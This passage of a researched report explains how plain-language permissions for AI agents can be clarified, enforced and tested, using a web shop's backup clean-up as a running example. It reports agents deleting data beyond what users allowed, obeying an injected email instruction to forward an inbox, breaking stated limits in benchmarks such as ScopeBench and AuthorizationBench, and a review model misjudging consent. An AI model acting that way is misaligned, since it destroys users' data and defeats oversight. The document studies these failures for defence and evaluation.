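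Their method first lists the possible goals as end states, such as `email_archived`, with a confidence score for each. In its simplest form, it treats the request as ambiguous if the top score is too low or too close to the second. It can also check for missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and goals that involve sending or deleting something. If the request is ambiguous, the model has access only to a tool for asking the user a question, so it can't delete anything by mistake.

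Suresh Babu and Shukla tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks. Agents carried out a wrong goal in 19.4% of runs with a version of the filter that always acted on the most likely goal, and in 2.5% with the new method. On the 40 ambiguous requests, the rate fell from 46.8% to 2.1%. But with the new method, users had to answer a needless question in 16.8% of runs with a clear request.

Much of this improvement comes from fixing a problem that the filter had created. By the same measure, agents that could see all 32 tools never carried out a wrong goal, although they completed only 53.5% of the tasks. Strong models also had little room to improve. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the tasks when it could see every tool and 100% with the new method, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 29.2% to 98.3%. The possible goals came from a prepared set, so the tests don't show what happens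 when a user wants something outside it.

Provenance analysis works later, when the agent has proposed a call but the harness has not yet run it. She and colleagues built a tool called ProvenanceGuard that tries to trace each part of the call to evidence in the context. It checks three things in order:

1. Does the chosen tool help with the current step of the task?
2. Does each parameter value come from the request or an earlier result? This check skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
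3. Would the context justify a different action equally well? The model that answers this does not see the proposed call, so it can't simply find reasons to support it.

If any check fails, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the harness can ask the user. Calls that only read data skip the checks.

Under the manager's original sentence, a call to delete the old production backups would probably pass the first two checks, because deleting them frees space and their paths come from the agent's own listing. The third check should block the call, because deleting only the test backups also fits the request. This check helps when the agent sees only one reading, because a second model interprets the request without knowing which reading the agent chose.

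She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the call was misaligned, running both on 11 models. The table shows the average results on recorded agent runs.

| Runs | Number | Measure | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions, mostly after underspecified requests | 148 | Missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions in office tasks | 62 | Missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
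| Correct actions, from the same benchmark as the first row | 34 | Blocked | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful office tasks | 326 | Blocked | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The increase in the third row is not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real one. ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per run and cost about one cent on the commercial models. It checks each call against the agent's own plan, so a call can pass if the plan was already wrong. Apart from skipping read-only tools, it also ignores the stakes, treating a trivial alternative the same as one that would save the shop's backups.

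### What agents gain by asking

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking helps in long tasks. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and had a language model identify pieces of information in the instructions, such as a file name or a deadline. They removed one or two pieces at a time and ran agents on the altered instructions to see whether the loss mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing on others still.

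This produced 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. Five models attempted them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus did not attempt the code repairs. The table shows the average share of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts.

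| Tasks | Incomplete versions | Full instructions | Incomplete | Incomplete, but the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using varied tools (MCP-Atlas) | 100 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 85 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 100 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking helped on average but rarely made up for all the missing information, even though the simulated user was always available and knew the answers, so *q* = 0.9 may be optimistic. Counting the best of three attempts is also lenient, since an agent that deletes the wrong files twice and the right ones once would count as successful.

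The models differed widely in how often they asked. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 also asked in 97% of the MCP-Atlas runs, even though agents could reliably work out the missing information in a fifth of those versions.

In a separate test on the office tasks, Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the versions with deletions but only 19.2% of the vague ones. They suggest that a vague phrase often leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may let it detect the gap. A user who doesn't yet know which file the agent should use is therefore better off writing "ask me which file" than "the relevant file". Agents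 are even less likely to detect an unstated limit, and Huang and colleagues estimated only small gains from asking about constraints.

Pu and colleagues also varied a note about the user's time in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt, running the 100 MCP-Atlas versions three times with each note. They scored the agent by the average share of each task's checkpoints it reached, which was 39.3% when it could not ask questions.

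| Note about the user | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

With the "very busy" note, the agent asked 124 questions, which raised the score by 16.7 points. Without the note, it asked 62 more and gained another 6.6 points. The note about the waiting user led to a further 80 questions but added only 2.3 points. A sentence or two from the principal can therefore change how often an agent asks. However, the notes did more than indicate how disruptive a question would be. The "very busy" note also told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, and the note about the waiting user told it not to guess. The shop's manager could likewise specify which mistakes justify an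 interruption, because "I'm busy" alone might discourage the agent from asking about production backups.

These figures don't show which questions were worth the user's time. The benchmark introduced in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem, and a solver calculates the "regret" for each missing fact, which is roughly how much worse the decision would be without it.

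### Approval prompts and fatigue

An agent asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks. In an approval prompt, the agent shows a person an action it has already chosen and asks them to accept or reject it.

The approval prompt's one major advantage is that the harness can show it under a fixed rule, so it appears even when the agent detects no ambiguity. But it presents only the agent's interpretation of the instruction, so the person has to notice that another was possible. Rejecting the action also doesn't specify what they wanted instead.

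People also get used to approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate alone does not prove fatigue, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

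Such prompts have a much lower *q* than the 0.9 in the shop example. If the manager were no more attentive than the testers, a prompt before the permanent deletion would be worth 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.17 = $85 early in a session, but only $25 after 50 other prompts. It would still be worth showing, but the earlier prompts would have reduced its value by more than two thirds. The decision to show a routine prompt should therefore account for the attention it takes away from later ones. That loss of attention is a good reason for the shop to let the agent list buckets without approval.

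Anthropic's own remedy is auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews commands. It appeared as a preview in March 2026 and became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

The reviewing model is less reliable when the user's consent is vague. In an earlier test described in the engineering post, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but hadn't mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The reviewing model can therefore misread a vague request just as Claude did.

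### What a good question contains

People seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users now accept 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. A good question should likewise give the person something to decide, by naming the competing readings and the consequences of each. Under the original permission, the shop's agent could ask the manager:

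> Your permission covers "old test files and backups". Does this include old production backups?
>
> - Yes: I will permanently delete 30 old production backups and 40 old test backups.
> - No: I will permanently delete only the 40 old test backups.
>
> I will leave all the backups in place until you answer.

Asking "Shall I go ahead with the clean-up?" would be much worse, because the manager could say yes while thinking only of test backups, and the agent would take the answer as permission to delete the production backups too.

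The example asks for only one decision. When Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, the most common type was poor question quality, mainly because agents combined several questions in one. The review also flagged misinterpretations of the user's reply in 8% to 30% of the runs with questions, depending on which model the agent used. A choice between two described actions leaves less room for misinterpretation.

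The same approach works when the target is unclear. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. It could have listed the jobs that might match, with the owner and start time of each, and asked which one to cancel.

The agent also has to ask someone with the authority to answer. In the shop, that is the manager, because a colleague cannot widen the permission. The manager should then add the answer to the permission, so the agent doesn't have to ask again at the next clean-up.

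## Turning plain-language permissions into enforced limits

Once the manager has answered the agent's question about production backups and added the answer to the permission, the text is clear. But the agent still has to interpret it correctly at every clean-up, and a sentence in a system prompt can't block a call that violates it. To block such calls, somebody has to rewrite the permission as a rule that a program can check.

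### From a sentence to a rule

Such rules commonly take the form of attribute-based access control (ABAC). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC for US federal agencies. An ABAC system checks a request against a policy using the attributes of the subject making it, the object, the operation and sometimes environment conditions such as the time. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department can view the medical records of heart patients. The rule doesn't name individual nurses, so a new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department.

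"Environment" is ambiguous here. In ABAC it means the circumstances of the request, but the web shop's "test" and "production" environments are attributes of the object.

The manager's rewritten permission could become this rule, in simplified notation:

```
permit delete_test_objects if
    subject.id = "storage-agent"
    and object.environment = "test"
    and today - object.upload_date > 90 days
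    and no folder in object.path is named "keep"
    and today <= 31 March 2027

permit list_objects if
    subject.id = "storage-agent"
    and today <= 31 March 2027

otherwise deny
```

The permission had seemed to have only one reading, yet the translator had to make five choices.

| Wording | Possible readings | Choice in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "You" | This agent only, or also any helper agents it starts | This agent only |
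| "Creation date" | When someone made the file, or when someone uploaded it | Upload date |
| "More than 90 days" | Calendar days, or periods of 24 hours | Calendar days |
| "In a folder named `keep`" | Directly in it, or at any depth below it | Any depth |
| "Ends on 31 March 2027" | At the start of that day, or at the end | At the end |

The manager may not be able to read the rule, but can read this table and approve or change each choice. When the permission exists only as prose, the model makes these choices itself on every run, and they usually don't appear in its output.

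The earlier example assumed a 2% chance that the agent misreads the permission at each of 50 clean-ups a year. Suppose a translator who turns the permission into a rule also has a 2% chance of misreading it. Then there is a 98% chance that all 50 clean-ups follow the right reading and a 2% chance that all 50 follow the wrong one. The expected number of bad clean-ups is one a year in both cases. But the rule is a fixed text that a reviewer can check for mistakes before the first deletion, although the software will enforce any mistake the reviewer misses every time.

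The rule omits two of the manager's sentences. "Stop deleting once you have freed the amount of space requested" needs a running total of the space freed and a number from the colleague's request. "If you are unsure whether it covers an object, leave the object in place" needs a measure of the agent's doubt, which no database records. Hu and colleagues write that the available attributes and the policy language are the only limits on what ABAC can express, but those limits kept the shop from enforcing "no longer needed" until its developers started moving needed objects into `keep`, which gave the software something to check.

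### What a token scope leaves unsaid

The shop's token already has an enforced limit, the scope `storage:write`, which is itself a very short specification in natural language. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many such tokens, defines a scope as a list of space-separated strings and leaves the meaning of each string to the authorization server. The server should document its scope requirements, but the standard doesn't define "write".

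A developer could reasonably take "write" to mean creating files, overwriting them, deleting them or all three. At the shop, "write" covers listing, uploading and deleting in every bucket. In an example from *task based authorization*, part of the documentation for the access-management system OpenFGA, "write" on a project lets a task read and edit the project and all its tickets. The PocketOS token also allowed more than its holder knew.

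Scope strings can only add access, so if the server offers none narrower than `storage:write`, the shop can't exclude the production buckets. The server may also grant a different scope from the one the client requested, but it must then state what it granted.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured alternative called `authorization_details`. They consider scopes sufficient for "give me read access to the resource owner's profile" but not for a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Each request contains one or more objects with a required `type`. Optional fields can list actions, locations, kinds of data, a specific resource and levels of privilege, and an API can add fields of its own. The shop's request might be:

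```
[
  { "type": "shop_storage",
    "actions": ["list"],
    "environments": ["test", "production"] },
  { "type": "shop_storage",
    "actions": ["delete"],
    "environments": ["test"],
    "minimum_age_days": 91 }
]
```

The shop needs two objects because, within one object, every action applies to everything listed. If it put both actions and both environments in one object, the token would also allow the agent to delete from production. The format therefore always resolves the kind of grouping question that "old test files and backups" left open by taking the widest reading.

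| | Scope strings | Structured details |
|---|---|---|
| Can the request limit an amount or a path? | Only if the server has defined a string for it | Yes, if the API has a field for it |
| How do the parts combine? | Each string adds access | Every combination within an object; separate objects add up |
| What happens to an unknown value? | The server may ignore or refuse it | The server must refuse it |
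| Who decides what "write" means? | The authorization server | The API's designer |

The last row shows that a structured request still needs clearly defined words. In one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, "write" access includes reading, but another API could treat the two separately. For the same reason, there is no standard way to tell which of two arbitrary requests covers more access.

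Neither format records what the access is for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant, who may receive them, or that access should end when the task does. The IETF draft *OAuth Mission* (2026) proposes tokens tied to an approved task. Under the draft, these tokens are sufficient for low-risk work, but agents that take consequential actions also require a check at run time, because issuing a token for a task does not involve evaluating each action.

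Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, go further and treat the request itself as the authorization. Current tokens allow an operator, such as "transfer", while their system is meant to allow only the operation the task implies, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, gives the example of moving a quarter of one's balance to another bank, which no fixed scope can express because the amount depends on the balance. The approach suits requests this exact, but "Free up some space before Monday" doesn't imply any particular deletion, so somebody would still have to decide how to interpret it.

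### Translating policies automatically

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) explains that managers and auditors often understand best who should have access, but writing the rules requires knowing a formal language such as Rego. Prose2Policy is one of several recent systems that use language models to translate plain-language policies into code.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which also describes a system for producing Rego, concludes that the main challenge is interpreting the text reliably and validating the result. A model can omit a condition or mishandle a prohibition, and the resulting rule may run without errors while giving too much access. For example, if a translator dropped the `keep` condition from the shop's rule, the agent could delete test objects that the developers still need.

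*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on translating help-desk-style requests about network access. Many popular models struggled, while a few recent ones exceeded 95% accuracy. Even at 95%, one request in 20 is translated incorrectly, which is a good reason to limit the model to interpreting requests, as the system does. Conventional code then updates the policy, and people decide whether to put it into use.

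Automatic tests can miss most errors in translating permissions into rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier but is translated into a rule that gives access to the whole record. Such a rule doesn't contradict or duplicate any other, so a consistency check won't find it. The researchers planted such errors in correct policies from their earlier system, Text2NGAC, and that system's five tests caught 9.2% of the errors.

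Their new system has a language model write an intermediate version of the policy, which a compiler with fixed rules turns into code. It also uses back-translation, turning the formal policy back into plain language so that it can be compared with the original. This should expose the medical record error. It is less suited to catching ambiguity, because the new sentence can be ambiguous in the same way as the old one. Suppose a model translates the manager's permission into a rule that covers all 75 backups. If the back-translation is "The agent may delete old test files and backups", it matches the original almost exactly, so the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake.

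The manager would do better to check a list of the objects the rule covers, because spotting 35 production backups on it doesn't require knowing Rego.

### Progent's rules for each task

A standing rule has to suit every task the agent might do. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead have a language model write a policy for each task and adjust it as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, with conditions on its arguments. The process has four steps:

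1. The policy model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy.
2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks the forbid rules and then the allow rules. It blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.
3. After a call returns, the policy model can propose a new policy that takes account of the result.
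4. A solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement always holds, compares the new policy with the old one.

If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* is a narrowing when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

A change that only narrows permissions takes effect immediately. If the new policy *P′* allows even one call that the old policy *P* did not, the change is an expansion and needs approval, which a person can give or the operator can automate.

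In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice requests in an email. At first the agent can only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes to allow the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that account only. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. The agent tries to obey, but the code blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

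Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of such attacks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and 6% of the updates were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

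Conditions on arguments stopped more attacks and allowed more useful work than a simpler defence that removed whole tools the task didn't seem to need. The simpler defence did worse because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

The tests are strong evidence that code can stop a call even when the agent has been misled. They are much weaker evidence about ambiguity, since the policy model worked from a user's request that the researchers assumed to be trustworthy. If that request has two readings, the policy model has to choose one, and the code then enforces that choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous initial task can produce a policy that allows too much. The solver can't catch this, because it compares each policy with the previous one, not with what the user meant. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)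 also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on whether the policies are correct and complete.

The shop would also have difficulty limiting deletions by age, because Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a call, and `delete_test_objects` takes paths, which don't include an object's age. After the agent has listed the buckets, the policy model could narrow the rule to the exact paths of the 240 eligible objects, but then a language model would again be deciding which objects qualify.

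Progent also supports fixed policies that apply to every task and that task-specific policies can't override. The manager could put the ban on deleting production backups in a fixed policy, if the backups' paths are recognisable.

### Matching scopes to a request

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the authorization server decide which tools an agent may use for a task. Normally the server receives only the scopes the agent asks for, so it can't check whether the user's task requires them. In the proposed design, a trusted program records the user's request before it reaches the agent and passes it to the server. The server then compares each tool the agent asks for with that request and issues a token for those that fit.

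Two methods of matching tools to tasks were tested. In the first, a language model describes an ideal tool for the task, and the server grants the agent's chosen tool if its description is the closest match to that ideal and similar enough. In the second, a model reads the task and the tool's name and description, then judges whether the tool is suitable.

To test these methods, they built a dataset called ASTRA by collecting 352 tools from 12 MCP servers and having GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them. They then simulated agents that asked for the right tools and agents that asked for wrong ones, mostly from the same server. They also used tasks from an existing dataset, Toucan.

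On single-tool ASTRA tasks, the similarity method granted about 1% of inappropriate requests but refused 45% of appropriate ones. The table shows the direct method's results. The figures for wrong grants follow from the accuracy and recall that El Helou and colleagues report, assuming appropriate and inappropriate requests were equally common.

| Dataset | Tools needed | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused |
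|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1 | 7% | 1% |
| ASTRA | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| ASTRA | 3 | 13% | 43% |
| Toucan | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Toucan | 2 | 24% | 12% |
| Toucan | 3 | 22% | 14% |

A task can fail if the server refuses any one of the tools it needs, so the risk of failure grows with the number of tools. El Helou and colleagues found that the false negative rate for this combined effect reached 0.78 for tasks with three tools.

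They attribute the lower refusal rate on Toucan to its wording. Its tasks often list the actions one by one, while ASTRA's tasks only imply which tools they need. A vague request can therefore cause trouble even when software limits the agent, in this case by getting the task blocked rather than by letting the agent overreach.

*CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better result with a small model trained to predict which privileges a request needs. The model found exactly the right set about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds, on tasks from ASTRA and another dataset. In this test, the system already knew all the available tools, and only the requests were new. The 91% figure doesn't separate errors that grant too much access from errors that grant too little.

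Even perfect matching would solve only part of the shop's problem, because a matcher can't grant a narrower scope than the service offers. "Free up some space" calls for a deletion tool, so the server would grant `storage:write`, which includes access to every production backup.

### Predicting what a user would allow

The systems described so far infer access from the task. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predict permissions from the user's earlier decisions. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools. Participants could allow or refuse sharing once, or tell the assistant to always or never share that data.

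The predictor gives a language model the person's previous decisions, some personal details and the answers that people with similar preferences would probably give. The test used 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions by 181 participants. In the table, "wrongly" means contrary to the participant's choice.

| Earlier questions the predictor could use | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly denied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
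| None | 30.6% | 34.3% | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% | 77.7% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% | 85.1% |

When the predictor handled only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but this left 74.1% of requests for the user to decide.

The error rate also varied by domain and type of data. The predictor wrongly denied 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants would have allowed. In the social domain, it wrongly allowed 23.3% of the requests they would have refused. A predictor with an average error rate of 15% could therefore be wrong much more often about the data a user cares about most.

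Even a correct prediction can be a bad permission, because the predictor learns people's mistakes too. No participant made an appropriate decision about every piece of data, and participants overshared more often than they undershared. When they wrongly thought a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Ambiguity seems to have contributed. Participants shared "workspace name" unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, and Wu and colleagues suggest they were unsure whether the tool needed it.

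Past decisions are a reasonable guide to stable preferences, such as whether someone minds sharing their music history, but a poor guide to whether they would approve a deletion. If a manager has approved ten clean-ups of test files, that is no evidence that they would approve deleting production backups.

### What to enforce and what to leave in text

The best argument for enforcement is that it works regardless of what the model has understood. Jason Lemkin's agent deleted his database despite a clear code freeze, and Summer Yue's instruction apparently dropped out of her agent's context. A rule in the storage server would still have applied in both cases. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls plain-language prompts an incomplete way to set permissions for similar reasons, and proposes converting them into structured permissions that people can review.

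The argument for judgement is that a rule covers only what its author included. The shop's rule would let the agent delete a test backup even if it had become the only intact copy of the customer records. An agent that understands why the shop keeps backups might leave it alone. The rule also blocks harmless actions, such as deleting a huge test file that a developer made by mistake last week and wants gone.

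A narrow rule blocks less useful work when its author can predict what the task needs. El Helou and colleagues' matcher predicted this badly for three-tool tasks, but Progent kept ordinary tasks working. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent trained to give its helper agents only the access they need. In a task about a disputed land boundary, it gave three helpers fewer tools and folders than the untrained model did, and they still completed the work. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, so it shows only that narrow access doesn't have to block useful work.

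An enforced rule can set an outer limit within which the agent uses judgement. Enforcement suits limits that depend on recorded facts, such as a label, path, date or amount, and bans on certain combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and forbidden combinations. A shop could use a forbidden combination to stop an agent from both reading customer records and emailing outsiders in one task. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets only the access that both scopes allow, and the prohibitions of both apply. The categories have to be specific enough to express the intended limit. For example, if the only type of action is "write", the rule can't allow uploads and forbid deletions.

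Some checks will remain uncertain, and a rule doesn't have to force these into a yes or a no. The checker in *MasDrift* (2026) can classify a call as a match, a mismatch or uncertain. If the checking model fails, the checker returns "uncertain" rather than permitting the call. The shop could send uncertain calls to the manager.

Applied to the manager's permission, the division might look like this:

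| Limit | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only test objects | The code of `delete_test_objects` | The server knows each object's label |
| Over 90 days old and not in `keep` | A rule at the storage server | The server knows dates and paths |
| No changes to bucket settings | The token, which should not give this access | No clean-up needs it |
| Ends on 31 March 2027 | The rule | Software can check a date |
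| A colleague can't widen the permission | The right to edit the rule, which only the manager has | The agent then has no wider access to give |
| Stop at the amount requested | Text, with a fixed maximum in the harness | The amount changes with each request |
| Leave an object in place if unsure | Text | Software has no record of the agent's doubt |
| Nobody can undo a deletion | Text | It is a reason for care, not a limit |

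The manager should also keep the enforced limits in the prompt. Otherwise the agent will discover them only when calls fail, and some agents respond to errors by looking for a more powerful tool. The prompt and the rule need to change together. If the manager shortens the limit to 60 days only in the prompt, the server will refuse deletions that the agent has permission to make. If the manager lengthens it to 180 days only in the prompt, the server will still allow the agent to delete a backup that is 91 days old.

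## Testing whether an agent stays within its permission

Even when the prompt and the rule match exactly, the agent can still try to delete the wrong objects. The web shop can test for this safely by running the agent on a copy of its storage. The test needs to check which objects the agent tries to delete as well as whether it finishes the job, because the agent could free 50 GB by deleting production backups.

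### Writing down the bounds before the run

Zhang and colleagues built the AuthorizationBench benchmark from their 44 documented cases, and its method also works for testing a single permission. Each task has an "authorization contract", *A = (I, C, O)*, made up of the instruction, the results that count as finishing and the actions outside the assignment. A run is complete if the agent achieves at least one result in *C* and an overreach if it takes at least one action in *O*. The benchmark scores these separately, so a run can be both.

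For the manager's rewritten permission, the contract might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The permission in the system prompt, and the colleague's request to free 50 GB |
| Completion | The agent frees at least 50 GB, or deletes every permitted object and reports how much it freed |
| Overreach | The agent deletes a production object, a test object no more than 90 days old or anything in a `keep` folder; changes a bucket's settings; or keeps deleting after it has freed 50 GB |

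The tester should write down how old a file must be before the agent may delete it, and should do so before the first run, because someone who has just watched the agent delete an 80-day-old test file may be tempted to decide that 80 days is old enough.

The agent should see only the instruction, not the list of forbidden actions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that look for security weaknesses, also keeps its list hidden, and matches each forbidden action to the clause that forbids it in the text the agent receives. If the shop's tester can't find such a clause for an action, the permission has a gap, and the test would fail the agent for breaking a limit that nobody gave it.

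A list of forbidden actions covers only what its author thought of, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The shop can avoid this by counting any change to storage as an overreach, except deleting a permitted object. This works because software can compare the whole storage before and after a run. It would work less well for an agent that writes emails, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

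### Keeping both paths open

If `delete_test_objects` refuses every production object, a test can't show whether the agent understood the permission or was merely blocked. The shop should therefore test the permission text with the software limits switched off in the copy, then test the whole set-up with them on.

A test task also needs a permitted route that works. Before Zhang and colleagues accepted a task, they had a small model follow the permitted and the forbidden route step by step, each in a fresh environment. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a slower permitted route and a tempting shortcut. When a person checked 20 of the tasks, the permitted route was feasible in only 14. For 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one model finished without overreaching. For the rest, it is hard to tell whether an agent that overreached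 could have finished the task within its permission.

Caldwell and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no permitted way to succeed. The agents looked for a secret code that they could reach only by breaking the stated limits, so any agent that submitted the code must have broken them. An estimated 13% to 66% of runs contained a violation, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on how often agents would break the limits if they had a permitted way to succeed.

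A test made up only of temptations has the opposite weakness, because an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *SudoBench* prevents this with 135 pairs of scenarios that use the same prompt but reverse what is authorised. A model passes a pair only if it complies in one scenario and refuses in the other. Each of the ten models passed fewer than 16% of the pairs without information about who or what was authorised, while the best results with that information were 67–73%. The shop could do the same by giving one test file an age of 100 days in one run and 80 days in another. The agent should delete the file in the first run and leave it in the second.

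Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a further check that needs no language model. They wrote cautious, moderate and overeager scripts to play the part of the agent. If *T* is the set of forbidden actions that the scorer detects for each script, they accept a scenario only when

*T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager)*

and the overeager script triggers at least one action that the cautious one does not. A scenario in which even the cautious script triggers everything can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. This check rejected none of the 505 candidates (the five rejections were all duplicates), so it has yet to show that it can catch a bad scenario. Still, two short scripts would quickly show the shop whether its scorer works at all.

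### Situations that invite overreach

An agent given a clear request in a tidy environment has little reason to overreach. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a source of pressure, which they call a trigger, to every task. Of the 14 triggers they list, five are in the principal's own instructions or settings and nine are elsewhere in the environment. The table applies six of them to the shop.

| Trigger | Example at the shop |
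|---|---|
| Vague authorization scope | "Free up some space" gives no stopping point |
| Semantic ambiguity | "Old test files and backups" has more than one reading |
| Earlier instruction that no longer applies | A note from last spring allows production backups to be deleted during a move to new servers |
| Tempting item next to the task | One huge production backup would free all the space needed |
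| Inconvenient permitted route | The agent has to name 240 paths, while deleting a folder takes one call |
| Persuasion by someone without authority | A colleague writes that nobody needs the old backups |

Of the 286 tasks, 44 come directly from the documented cases. The other 242 are variants in which Zhang and colleagues changed the setting, the consequences or the trigger.

AuthorizationBench does not report the overreach rate for each trigger, so it can't show how much overreach vague or ambiguous instructions cause. It only compares ordinary pressures with malicious ones, such as a forged approval. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. But the ordinary pressures include inconvenience, outdated notes and persuasion as well as ambiguity. UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench are better evidence about ambiguity because they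 varied the wording itself.

### What AuthorizationBench found

Zhang and colleagues ran every task once in each of 24 set-ups, which combined four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), low and high reasoning effort, and three harnesses. The overall overreach rate was 19.2%. Rates for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

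They built the tasks from cases in which agents had gone wrong and added pressure to each, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overreach in one of them is too strong. Cao and colleagues are more careful and call their own benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use.

Finishing a task gave no indication of whether the agent had stayed within its permission:

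| | Stayed within permission | Overreached |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 5,118 runs | 1,209 runs |
| Did not complete it | 431 runs | 106 runs |

Agents overreached in 19.1% of the completed runs and 19.7% of the uncompleted runs. Across the 24 set-ups, the correlation between the completion rate and the overreach rate was zero (p = 0.99).

Cao and colleagues reach a different conclusion. In their tests of 13 models, those that completed more tasks also overreached more, as these four illustrate:

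| Model | Completed | Overreached | Completed without overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

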